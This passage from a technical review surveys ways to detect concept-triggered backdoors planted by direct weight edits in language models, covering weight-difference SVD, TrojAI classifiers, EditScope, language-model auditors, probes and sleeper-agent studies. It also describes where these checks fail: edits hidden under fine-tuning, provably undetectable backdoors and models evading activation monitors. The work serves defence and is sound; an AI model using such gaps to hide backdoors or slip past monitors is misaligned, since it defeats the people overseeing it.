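Another way to expose the backdoor may be to take the same chats and look for what those with the highest and lowest values along each direction have in common. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 94 of these extreme chats, or 1.8%, mentioned the name, compared with at most four for each of five other models. This kind of audit can only find behaviour that some chat sets off, so it is easier when the trigger is a common subject.

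The method should work well on a direct concept edit in one respect, because the largest output direction in the changed matrix would be L, the vector that produces the payload. Nobody appears to have tested this. The response to a concept also varies with the concept score, so prompts only loosely related to the concept may stay within the normal range.

### Matching a key to a library of concepts

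An inspector could instead extend the method of Sun and colleagues from names to subjects. The inspector would collect prompts on several hundred subjects, run them through the reference model and average the inputs to the edited matrix for each subject. Subtracting the overall average from each subject's average would give a library of concept vectors to compare with the recovered key.

In theory, chance matches should be easy to rule out. Two random directions in 14,336 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.008 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.3 would stand out. But real concept vectors are not random, and those for related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, overlap. The library might therefore only narrow the search to a group of related subjects, but a tester would still know where to look.

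The match would also be weaker if the attacker derived the concept direction from different prompts or at a different position in the text. Some subjects would be missing from the library. To cover these, the inspector could run a large, varied collection of text through the reference model and read the passages whose activations point furthest along the recovered key. This would resemble the audit of extreme conversations, but use the edit's input direction instead of its output direction.

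There seems to be no published attempt to match recovered keys against a concept library. The closest work is *Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, which trains a model in two opposite ways, for example with and against a behaviour, and takes the difference in weights as a vector for that behaviour. It then uses these vectors to monitor how weights change during training. This method tests whether a weight change resembles a known behaviour, so it is more relevant to the payload than to the trigger.

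### An edit beneath honest fine-tuning

All this is much harder if someone fine-tunes the model after editing it. The uploader may do so as a cover, or an innocent third party may build on a model without knowing about the edit. The difference then has two parts:

D = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ + F

where F is the change from fine-tuning. The inspector sees only their sum.

Random matrix theory gives a first idea of how strong the edit must be to remain visible. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) studied the effect of adding a low-rank signal to a large random matrix of noise. They proved that the largest singular value of the sum separates from those of the noise only when the signal's singular value is above a sharp threshold. Otherwise, it stays where it would be with noise alone.

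Suppose the entries of F are independent random numbers with standard deviation s, and the matrix has m rows and n columns. Their general formula then gives a threshold of

s(mn)^(1/4)

For a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, the product mn is about 58.7 million and its fourth root is about 88, so an edit needs a singular value above about 88s to be visible. If fine-tuning typically moved each weight by 0.0001, this threshold would be about 0.009. The largest singular value of the noise is about 184s, so an edit can be visible even when its singular value is below that of the noise.

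The inspector may detect an edit just above the threshold but be unable to identify it, because the measured input direction is still mostly noise. Even for an edit of 200s, the theory gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.84 between the measured and true input directions. Multiplying by C can then make the estimate less accurate, because it enlarges errors in the directions that ordinary text uses most.

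A good list of candidate keys, such as a concept library, might let the inspector find weaker edits that SVD alone would miss. If r is a unit vector along C⁻¹k for a candidate key k, random noise alone gives Dr a length of about 64s, with a spread of only about 0.7s. An edit with a singular value of 30s, far below the threshold, would raise this length to about 71s if the candidate matched it exactly. This calculation also assumes that the noise is random.

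Real fine-tuning is not random in this sense. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that the noise has no isolated large singular values and that the signal's directions are unrelated to the noise. LoRA breaks the first assumption by design because it restricts the weight change to a few directions. The second fails because training that starts from an edited model makes adjustments that depend on what the edit already does.

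The structure comes from the way training changes a weight matrix W. With plain gradient descent, every token in the training text adds a column times a row to W, where the row is the input W received for that token. Zhong and Raghunathan show that repeated training on a single input therefore produces a rank-one change, however many steps it takes. With varied text on one subject, the rows tend to share directions that represent the subject. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* likewise finds that the weights of fine-tuned models carry information about the data used to fine-tune them.

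This could produce false alarms. A model legitimately fine-tuned for programming may have a strong input direction close to the library's vector for computer science, just as a backdoored model would. The match would show only that the change concerns computer science, so the inspector would still have to find out what it does.

Legitimate training may also produce the largest singular values. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their audit to standard instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, the leading directions reflected refusals, mathematics, translation and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In one of the models with poisoned feedback, the direction they singled out as cleanly separating triggered prompts from the rest had only the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix, so an inspector who examined only the first few directions would have missed it.

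SVD can also merge an edit with a legitimate change. Suppose fine-tuning adds [[0, 0], [0, 3]] to the two-by-two update [[0, 0], [3, 0]]. The sum, [[0, 0], [3, 3]], still has rank one, but its singular value is about 4.2. Its input direction is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the edit's key and fine-tuning's direction, so the inspector would recover neither. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a post that accompanies *Watch the Weights*, acknowledges this kind of limit, noting that the method assumes SVD picks out the right directions and cannot handle superposition, where a model stores several features in overlapping directions.

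The results for the models with poisoned feedback are still somewhat encouraging. Zhong and Raghunathan compared these models with a base model that had not yet had any safety training, so the difference contained all of that training as well as the backdoor, and the monitor still caught nearly every triggered prompt. However, the attacker installed those backdoors during that same training and used a fixed string as the trigger. Sun and colleagues recovered over 95% of subjects after up to ten successive rounds of editing, but they did not add honest fine-tuning. Both teams also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about these methods can disguise a change, so finding nothing suspicious in a comparison does not prove that a model is free of malicious edits.

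The uploader's description of the training can help separate the two parts. If the uploader reports a LoRA run of rank 16, the difference in each matrix should have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding. A rank of 17 in one W_down matrix would need an explanation, and so would any change in a matrix that the run was not supposed to modify. Full fine-tuning sets no such limit, but the inspector can at least choose the closest available ancestor as the reference, because comparing an instruction-tuned model with its base version adds all the instruction tuning to F.

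## Looking for an edit without the original weights

An inspector cannot always obtain a trusted original. The uploader may conceal which model they started from, or an employee may have tampered with a model before its developer first released it. The inspector then has only the sum

W_suspect = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

and knows neither part. Subtraction is impossible, so the inspector has to judge whether the matrix looks normal, and needs something else to compare it with.

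### Classifiers trained on other models

One option is to collect many models, some known to be clean and some known to have backdoors, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Reese and colleagues describe the procedure that several TrojAI teams followed:

1. Compute summary statistics for every weight matrix, such as its smallest and largest entries, mean, standard deviation and leading singular values.
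2. Join these into one long list of numbers for each model.
3. Train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on the lists and their labels.
4. Compute the same list for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

The classifier never runs the suspect model, so the inspector doesn't need prompts or a guess about the trigger. This would be an advantage against concept triggers. The method is also fast. In six of seven TrojAI rounds, a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) processed all the models in under an hour per round.

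Linear weight analysis uses individual weights instead of the summaries. It tests how well each weight on its own separates clean from backdoored models, keeps the 1,000 best and combines them in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The table gives the AUC of both methods. The linear method has two columns, one with and one without first subtracting a reference model's weights from those of each model.

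| Round and task | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear, with reference | Linear, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11, image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
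| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these figures are high, but the exceptions are hard to predict. The linear method did very well on the object detection models of round 10. On those of round 13, it did little better than guessing, while another detector reached 0.93. Round 15 is closest to the problem of edited language models because its models answered questions about text. In that round, the linear method's AUC fell from 0.97 with a reference model to 0.90 without one.

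Comparing individual weights makes sense only if a given position in the matrix means the same thing in every model. This fails for models trained from scratch, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges the matrices but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes the effect of neuron order. On one set of small digit-recognition networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But it discards information about position, and on one group of fine-tuned image models it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. An edited language model usually descends from a published one and keeps its neurons in the same order, so an inspector would probably do better without sorting. Reordering the neurons does not change a matrix's singular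 values, so these can be compared without sorting.

### A signature in the final layer

Detecting a backdoor in some image classifiers doesn't require a collection of other models, because the backdoor makes one row of weights in the final layer stand out. This layer has one row for each class. If the trigger must make the classifier label any image as a stop sign, for example, the stop-sign row has to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the other rows. A team from the University of California, San Diego, found that this row accumulates unusually large positive weights when the layer's inputs are never negative, as in most common image networks.

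The team added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test to the sums. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range. If five rows had sums of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12, the gap would be 8 and the range 10, so Q would be 0.8 and the last row would look suspicious. Normal variation differs between architectures, so the team still used known clean and backdoored models to set the threshold where it could.

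Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature in backdoored models that classify code and did not find it. The signature is even less suited to detecting direct edits to a language model. The model's final layer has a row for each of many thousands of tokens, and a ROME-style edit changes a matrix in the middle of the network, leaving the final layer untouched.

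### Overfitting and model size

A classifier can also learn the peculiarities of the models in its training set, and then fail on others. Reese and colleagues tested this on three early rounds of image classifiers, from August 2020 to February 2021, by running each round's detectors on the models from the other two. They included submitted detectors whether or not they used weight analysis. One team's entries did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's entries for the last of the three rounds did well on that round's models but not on earlier ones. However, one team's later detectors generalised more broadly than its first.

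They also compared results on the training models, which the teams had received, with results on models NIST had withheld. Three successive entries from one team scored very well on the training models and poorly on the withheld ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones, a sign that the team had reduced the overfitting.

These are old results on small image models, but a later analysis of detectors across the programme had similar results. Many detectors still worked when the architecture or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. An inspector who downloads a model from a repository rarely knows these details, and so cannot choose a detector to match them.

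The final report finds that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex architectures. ICSI saw detection decline as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. The report offers two explanations. A large model has room for many small changes that together produce a strong effect, and it also yields more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

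Only the second explanation clearly applies to a rank-one edit, which is concentrated in one matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 attention and MLP matrices, and a classifier would have to learn that a slight oddity in any one of them matters. The inspector could produce the edited half of a training set with little compute, because a direct edit needs no training run. Clean examples are harder to get. Thousands of edits to one published model would teach the classifier only what that model looks like.

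The report describes a method for inspectors with few or no labelled examples. It trains new "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then uses a statistical test to compare the suspect's L1 norm (sum of absolute values) with those of the students, since a backdoored model tends to differ from its students. This was among the most successful methods in that setting. It could work less well against concept triggers, because the text used to train the students may cover the trigger subject, in which case the students would learn the backdoor too.

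### The edit among the largest singular values

Another approach is to compare parts of the suspect matrix with each other. An edit has to override what the layer would otherwise do, so it may be one of the largest components in the matrix's singular value decomposition. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests this idea by decomposing the suspect matrix alone.

In the earlier two-by-two example, the edit turned the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, into [[1, 0], [3, 1]], whose singular values are 3.30 and 0.30. The edited matrix's top input direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which is 17 degrees from the true key, (1, 0). An inspector who had never seen the original would therefore recover the key fairly well. The estimate is slightly off because the original matrix also contributes to the top piece.

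The same edit is much harder to see in a matrix that already has a large singular value. If the original matrix were [[1, 0], [0, 10]], the edited matrix would be [[1, 0], [3, 10]], with singular values of 10.44 and 0.96. Its top input direction would be 73 degrees from the key, because that direction mostly reflects the original 10.

Real models show both patterns. For ROME edits to single facts, the paper compared the row directions of the true update with those of each leading piece of the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, the cosine similarity with the first piece was 0.98, so the two directions were almost identical. In GPT-J, it was 0.77 for the first piece and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3, it was only 0.20 for the first piece, and the second, third and fourth pieces resembled the edit more closely. The edit was still among the leading pieces, but an inspector would not know which to examine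 or how to combine them.

Without the original weights, the whole matrix W counts as noise in the random matrix formula used earlier for fine-tuning. If the entries of W behaved like random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, an edit to Llama-3.1-8B would need a singular value above about 1.8 to be visible, 200 times the threshold in the fine-tuning example. Trained matrices are not random and have large singular values of their own, so even an edit above this threshold may not have the largest singular value.

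These experiments did not include concept edits, but the ROME formula sets a minimum for their size. The edit's singular value is the length of L multiplied by the length of C⁻¹k, and this can never be less than

|v − Wk| / |k|

where the vertical bars denote length. A concept key represents only one part of the layer's input, so it may be shorter than the key for a named person or place, which represents the whole input. If it were half as long and the change in output were the same, the minimum would double. Concept edits might therefore stand out more than edits to single facts, though this depends on how large a change the payload requires.

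### A test for edited weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* also turns the idea into a test that does not require finding the edit. The test removes the largest piece of the matrix, then the two largest, and so on up to the 15 largest, which gives 16 versions of the model including the one with nothing removed. Removing pieces this way can also undo some edits. Each version continues 100 passages of Wikipedia text by five tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The test counts the different continuations of each passage.

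If the leading pieces contain an artificial change, removing them should change the output more, even on unrelated text. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with unedited weights and 2.46 with ROME-edited weights. The difference was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 and 1.84.

An inspector could run this test without knowing the trigger, and it should not matter whether the trigger is a word or a concept. But a difference in averages does not show how often the test would misjudge an individual model. The figures for unedited weights also came from the same models before editing, which this inspector doesn't have. A clean model from another family might score 1.8. Comparing each layer with its neighbours in the same model might provide a baseline if clean layers respond to the operation in similar ways.

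### Naming the edited answer with EditScope

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* introduces another tool, EditScope, that tries to name what an edit makes the model say. If an edit made the model claim that the Greek army has its headquarters in Glasgow, EditScope should output "Glasgow". The method treats the edited matrix as the input to be read:

1. Make several hundred edits to the model, each with a known new answer, and save the edited matrices.
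2. Insert one of these matrices into the model and feed the model the same five meaningless tokens every time.
3. Train the other weights in one layer until the model responds with the answer that belongs to the inserted matrix.
4. Insert the suspect matrix and read the response.

Because the tokens never change, the model can find the answer only in the matrix. The training set had 600 edited matrices covering 20 types of fact, such as a person's employer or a company's location. With ROME edits, EditScope gave the right answer 99.4% of the time for GPT2-XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. With a variant of ROME, the lowest accuracy was 88.5%. On 11 types of fact absent from training, accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 99.7%.

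Accuracy was high when the trained layer was the edited layer or an earlier one, and fell steadily the further the trained layer was after the edited one. The paper attributes the good results mainly to a side effect of editing, which makes the model assign the new answer a far higher probability than it assigns ordinary facts.

Training EditScope still requires the original model, because its training matrices were edits of that model. An inspector who has the original can simply subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The tool would be more useful if someone else trained it and shared it with inspectors who have no reference model, or if it worked on close relatives of the model it was trained on. It was also trained only on edited matrices, so it cannot report that a matrix is clean and would output an answer for any matrix it was given.

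EditScope may also fail on concept backdoors, and the first problem is the payload. In every example EditScope was trained on, the edit pushed the model strongly towards a short answer, usually a name. EditScope might recognise a payload that makes the model write "No.", because it is similar. But a payload that makes the model answer harmful questions has no fixed answer. At best, EditScope might produce an opening word such as "Sure", which would tell the inspector little.

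Finding the trigger is a separate problem, because EditScope reads the value that the edit writes, while the subject that sets off the edit is in the key. For edited facts, the new answer narrows the search, since only some questions could sensibly have "Glasgow" as an answer. But knowing that a model has become willing to answer harmful questions does not indicate whether the trigger is computer science or chemistry. An inspector could try training a similar tool on several hundred concept edits to name the trigger subject, though it is unknown whether the tool would recognise subjects missing from its training set.

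### Language models as auditors

A general-purpose language model can examine weights much as a human analyst would, by computing statistics and investigating anomalies. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They gave each one 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints (saved sets of model weights), one at a time. The edits changed fewer than ten neurons in a checkpoint's last MLP block.

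The auditor had two hours per checkpoint to inspect the weights, run the model and answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". It had no reference weights and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit. The last column below includes the "undetermined" answers and four audits that failed.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
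| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints and only one clean one. However, it never declared any checkpoint clean, so a model it does not flag could still be edited. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict more often, but 47 of the 143 checkpoints it called clean had been edited. An inspector could take a flag from either auditor seriously, at least for this kind of edit, but should not clear a model because of a clean verdict.

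Zeng and colleagues then studied how the language models had spotted the edits and turned what they learned into two simple checks. Both look for neurons whose weight vectors are unusually long or short for their layer. They based three more checks on the structure of the edit itself, such as whether a neuron's output vector points towards a particular token. They used a logistic regression to combine the five results into one probability, fitting it on 151 of the checkpoints and testing it on the other 66.

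| Checks used | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the language models' audits | 91.43% | 32.26% |
| Three from the structure of the edit | 80.00% | 9.68% |
| All five | 91.43% | 9.68% |

With all five checks, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Among the methods discussed here, this is the best reported result for finding direct edits without a reference model, and the detector needs only a few calculations per neuron. But all 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models, and most were variants of one another with different settings, so the training set probably contained close relatives of the test checkpoints. In the same situation, TrojAI's detectors looked better than they were. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits.

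The five checks would probably not find a ROME-style concept edit. They examine only the last MLP block and look for single neurons that stand out. A ROME edit usually changes a middle layer and adds a multiple of L to every column of W_down, which spreads a small change over thousands of neurons. To find it, the checks would need to look for an unusual direction in the matrix instead of an unusual neuron. Astra and Opus 5.5 were free to look anywhere and might adapt more easily, but their results on ROME edits are unknown.

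### Reading the weights without running code

Auditors do much worse when they cannot compute anything. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute in which Astra could read weights as plain text but could not run code. The researchers gave Astra two small language models with 190 million weights each, told it that one was poisoned and asked which. The poisoned model had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

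Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from a little extra training at the end. Guessing would get all 10 right only about once in 1,000 attempts, but it would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time. Goworek and colleagues accept that the 7 out of 10 result is not good evidence of skill.

One case was easier partly because the two models came from separate training runs and differed throughout. Astra found a few rare tokens that had trained weights in one model but looked untrained in the other. It identified these tokens as the trigger, although they probably came from the gibberish in the payload. In the harder case, the poisoned model was derived from the clean one. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would have isolated the change immediately, but Astra could not subtract millions of numbers.

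Another test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases when that adapter made the model lie or run a scam all the time. When the malicious behaviour was a backdoor, Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 of 32 at a higher setting, about what guessing would give. It did not identify the trigger keyword or the hidden behaviour in any of these 64 backdoor attempts.

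These backdoors came from training, and a direct edit might leave a more concentrated trace. The models were also tiny by current standards. In a separate experiment with small game-playing networks, Astra could usually tell from the weights where objects appeared on the board, but mostly missed what the player's actions did. An auditor with this weakness might notice unusual weights without being able to explain their effect, and a backdoor's effect determines whether the finding matters.

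### False alarms in a repository

The earlier repository example showed how false alarms outnumber correct ones when malicious edits are rare. The same calculation is possible with the measured rates of the five-check detector. Suppose one model in 1,000 carries a malicious edit, and an inspector applies the detector to 100,000 models:

| | Number of models | Share flagged | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
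| Edited | 100 | 91.43% | 91 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 9.68% | 9,670 |

The detector would raise about 9,760 alarms, of which 91 (0.9%) would be correct. The other accused uploaders would have done nothing wrong.

Raising the true positive rate to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms to only about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of its current value. The current value is also uncertain because it is based on three errors among 31 clean checkpoints, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%. A tester would need around 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm to show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

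Astra's audits would produce fewer false alarms. At its measured rates, about 7% of the models it flagged in the same repository would really be edited. The inspector could save effort by running the detector first and having Astra audit only the models it flags. If the two made mistakes independently, about 41% of the models flagged by both would really be edited, though the pair would catch only two-thirds of the edits. Independence is doubtful because the detector's checks partly imitate those made by language models, so both could wrongly flag an unedited model that has an unusual neuron.

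Reese and colleagues similarly recommend using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger reconstruction to verify what it flags. They reason that weight analysis produces only a probability, while a reconstructed trigger is evidence that others can check. This matters when an accusation could damage an honest developer's reputation.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better detectors can reduce these error rates, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoored models cannot be distinguished from clean ones noticeably better than by guessing, using any method that runs in a reasonable amount of time.

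They proved two results, for inspectors with different access to the model. In the first, the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs. For any classifier, an attacker can build a backdoored version such that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the two versions disagree, even by querying both. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most of modern computer security already depends on.

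The second result is more worrying for weight analysis, because it holds even when the inspector sees all the weights and the training data. But it covers only simple networks in which the first layer is made of random numbers and training adjusts only the later layers. The attacker also has to control how those random numbers are chosen. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including one related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption. Researchers widely believe this but have not proved it.

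Neither result shows that a ROME edit is undetectable. The second result does not cover transformers, and it compares the backdoored model with a freshly trained clean one, whose random numbers the inspector cannot know in advance. A published model's weights are fixed, so anyone with a trusted copy can detect a change. The theorem does rule out a practical test that finds every possible backdoor from the weights alone, and Reese and colleagues list defences against cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems that TrojAI left open.

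Concept triggers also conflict with the first result's guarantee, because they respond to ordinary questions about their subject. The backdoor in that result responds only to inputs prepared by the holder of the secret key, so a tester will practically never set it off by accident. A tester who happens to set off a concept trigger must still recognise the payload, which is easy if the model answers "No." and harder if it gives slightly biased advice.

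## What concept probes can and cannot see in an edited model

Unlike weight analysis, probes show how the model handles a particular prompt. An inspector worried about a computer science trigger might train a probe for computer science, but its scores will usually be normal even if the model has been edited, because the edit leaves the model's representation of the subject intact and changes only what the model does with it.

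### Training and reading a linear probe

A linear probe turns the activations h at one layer and one token position into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant that places the boundary at zero, so a positive score means the property is present. The concept score described earlier is the same calculation without b.

To train a probe, the inspector runs the model on prompts with and without the property, records h for each, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest choice of w is the difference between the group averages. If prompts about computer science average (3, 1) and other prompts average (1, 1), then w is (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the boundary halfway between them. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as computer science. Logistic regression, a common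 alternative, adjusts w and b to reduce errors on the training prompts.

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to build the probe. A concept probe is built from prompts labelled by subject, and its score indicates whether a subject is present. A payload probe is built from examples labelled by behaviour, and its score indicates whether the model is producing the payload or is about to.

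Neither score can show from a single prompt that someone has edited the model. A clean model also has a high concept score on a question about computer science, and it may have a high payload score because "No." is the right answer. The inspector has to compare the scores with those of a reference model or with the same model's scores on other subjects.

### How one edit moves the activations

Suppose the inspector runs the same text through the reference model and a model with a single ROME-style edit. All layers before the edited one have the same weights in both models, so their activations are identical, as are those inside the edited layer up to the input of W_down. A concept probe at any of these points gives the same score in both models.

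Let q be the input that W_down receives for a text x. Rearranging the ROME formula gives

W_new q = Wq + a(x)d

where d = v − Wk is the full change that the edit makes for its key, and

a(x) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

is a number that measures how strongly the text activates the edit. (It is unrelated to the attention output *a* in the earlier equation.) It equals 1 when q is the key itself. The layer adds its output to the running vector, so h becomes h + a(x)d, and the probe's score becomes

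w · (h + a(x)d) + b = old score + a(x)(w · d)

The score changes only if a(x) and w · d are both non-zero. If the text does not activate the edit, a(x) is zero and no probe at any layer can distinguish the two models. If w is perpendicular to d, a probe just after the edit cannot detect the change, even when the backdoor is fully active.

Suppose activations after the edited layer have two entries, one for computer science and one for the payload, and that d = (0, 3). The concept probe has w = (1, 0) and the payload probe has w = (0, 1), both with b = −1.

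| Prompt | a(x) | Model | Activations | Concept score | Payload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.9 | Reference | (2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Computer science | 0.9 | Edited | (2, 2.7) | 1 | 1.7 |
| Cookery | 0.1 | Reference | (0.2, 0) | −0.8 | −1 |
| Cookery | 0.1 | Edited | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The concept probe classifies both prompts correctly in both models, so its results do not reveal the edit. The payload score rises above zero only when the edited model processes the computer science prompt.

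In a real model, w and d are rarely exactly perpendicular. With w = (1, 0.1), the concept score for the computer science prompt would rise by 0.27. But the running vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. The concept score would then change by less than 2% as much as the score from a probe of the same length pointing along d, and a change that small is easy to miss among the normal differences between prompts.

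The result changes if the inspector trains a new concept probe on the edited model. The edit then also shifts the activations for the training prompts about computer science, so the difference between the averages includes part of d. If the two prompts in the table are used in place of the averages, w would be (1.8, 0) in the reference model and (1.8, 2.4) in the edited one, a rotation of 53 degrees. Probes for subjects that do not activate the edit would hardly rotate. The retrained probe would still classify subjects correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal the edit. An inspector would have to compare its direction with the direction of the reference model's probe, and nobody appears to have tried this as a test for edits.

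The formula for the shift is exact only immediately after the edited layer. Later layers process the shifted vector, and attention carries its effect to other tokens, so a probe at a later layer may detect a change that an earlier one missed. The comparison also requires identical text, because once the edited model writes different words, even the early layers have different activations.

### Detecting edited facts

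The most direct evidence comes from edits to single facts. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could separate a model's edited facts from its unedited ones, a task they call DEED (detecting knowledge edits). They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. The last two use a separately trained network to calculate the weight changes. For each combination of model, method and fact collection, they attempted 1,000 edits and kept those that still worked with a reworded prompt.

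The classifier received the last layer's activations at the prompt's final token, the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. It combined many simple decision trees, so it was not strictly a linear probe. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, as ranges over the two models and two fact collections. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flags). Half the test facts were edited, so guessing scores about 50%.

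| Editing method | Activations and probabilities | Activations only | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0 | 86.0–96.8 | 89.2–96.4 |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7 | 65.3–80.2 | 67.5–86.7 |
| MEND | 53.6–81.4 | 52.5–60.4 | 73.0–81.9 |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0 | 48.5–62.6 | 65.2–74.0 |
| None (control) | 46.2–49.8 | 46.2–49.6 | 46.3–50.6 |

ROME, the basis of Concept-ROT, was the easiest method to detect. Youssef and colleagues attribute the clear separation in its activations to the edited model's overconfidence in the new answer. For MEND and MALMEN, detection from activations alone was often little better than guessing. In most cases, the ten highest probabilities worked nearly as well as the top 1,000, so a customer without the weights could also use the method if the provider reveals those ten.

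Another experiment supports the derivation above. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer. ROME edits layer 7 of GPT-J, and on one collection the classifier's F1 was between 44% and 48% for the first seven layers, no better than guessing. It rose to 57% at layer 8, 76% at layer 10 and 89% at layer 13. The rise is probably gradual because ROME acts at the last token of the subject's name, while the classifier uses the last token of the prompt, so attention has to carry the effect from one token to the other. F1 stayed near 90% before falling to 85% in the final layer. An inspector should therefore use a layer some way past the suspected edit, but not the last one.

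The inspector does not need to know any of the attacker's edits to train such a classifier. Youssef and colleagues trained one on their own edits to the base models, then applied it to edited versions of two models fine-tuned from them. F1 for ROME edits was between 91% and 95%. When they also switched to a different fact collection, it was between 83% and 91%. They always trained and tested on the same editing method, so these results assume the inspector knows which method the attacker used.

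A more serious limitation is that the classifier classifies one fact at a time, so the inspector must supply a list of candidate facts. Youssef and colleagues left detecting whether a model contains any edit at all to future work. Their precision and recall figures for ROME imply that the classifier wrongly flags between 1.4% and 8.7% of unedited facts. If a list of 10,000 facts contained one edit, the inspector would have to check roughly 140 to 870 false alarms.

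The classifier also performed worse when edited and unedited facts had the same answer. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3% on one collection and from 77.9% to 72.8% on the other. Some of its success therefore came from differences between answers rather than from traces of editing.

A concept trigger would shorten the list, since an inspector could cover several hundred subjects with a few prompts each. The classifier might still miss some payloads. A model edited to answer "No." would probably be overconfident in much the same way as one with an edited fact, but a model edited to answer harmful questions can begin its reply in many ways, so its next-token probabilities may look ordinary.

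### Probes for trained backdoors

Evidence on payloads other than false facts comes from backdoors that researchers installed by training. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then write vulnerable code or insult the user. They derived the probe direction from generic pairs of statements. In one pair, the user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one version and no in the other.

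*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe can be fitted on data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The inspector projects the activations at a new prompt's final token onto the probe's direction and treats a high value as a warning. The best of these probes had an AUC above 0.99, and they performed well across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic's explanation is that a prominent direction in the models' activations represented whether the models were about to misbehave.

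This is encouraging for an inspector who does not know the payload, but the test prompts included the triggers, which an inspector would not know either. Other researchers have since suggested that the sleeper agents may have been too simple to represent harder cases, and have questioned whether such probes work on models that learned to deceive without anyone intending it. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that language models can also learn to evade activation monitors they did not encounter in training.

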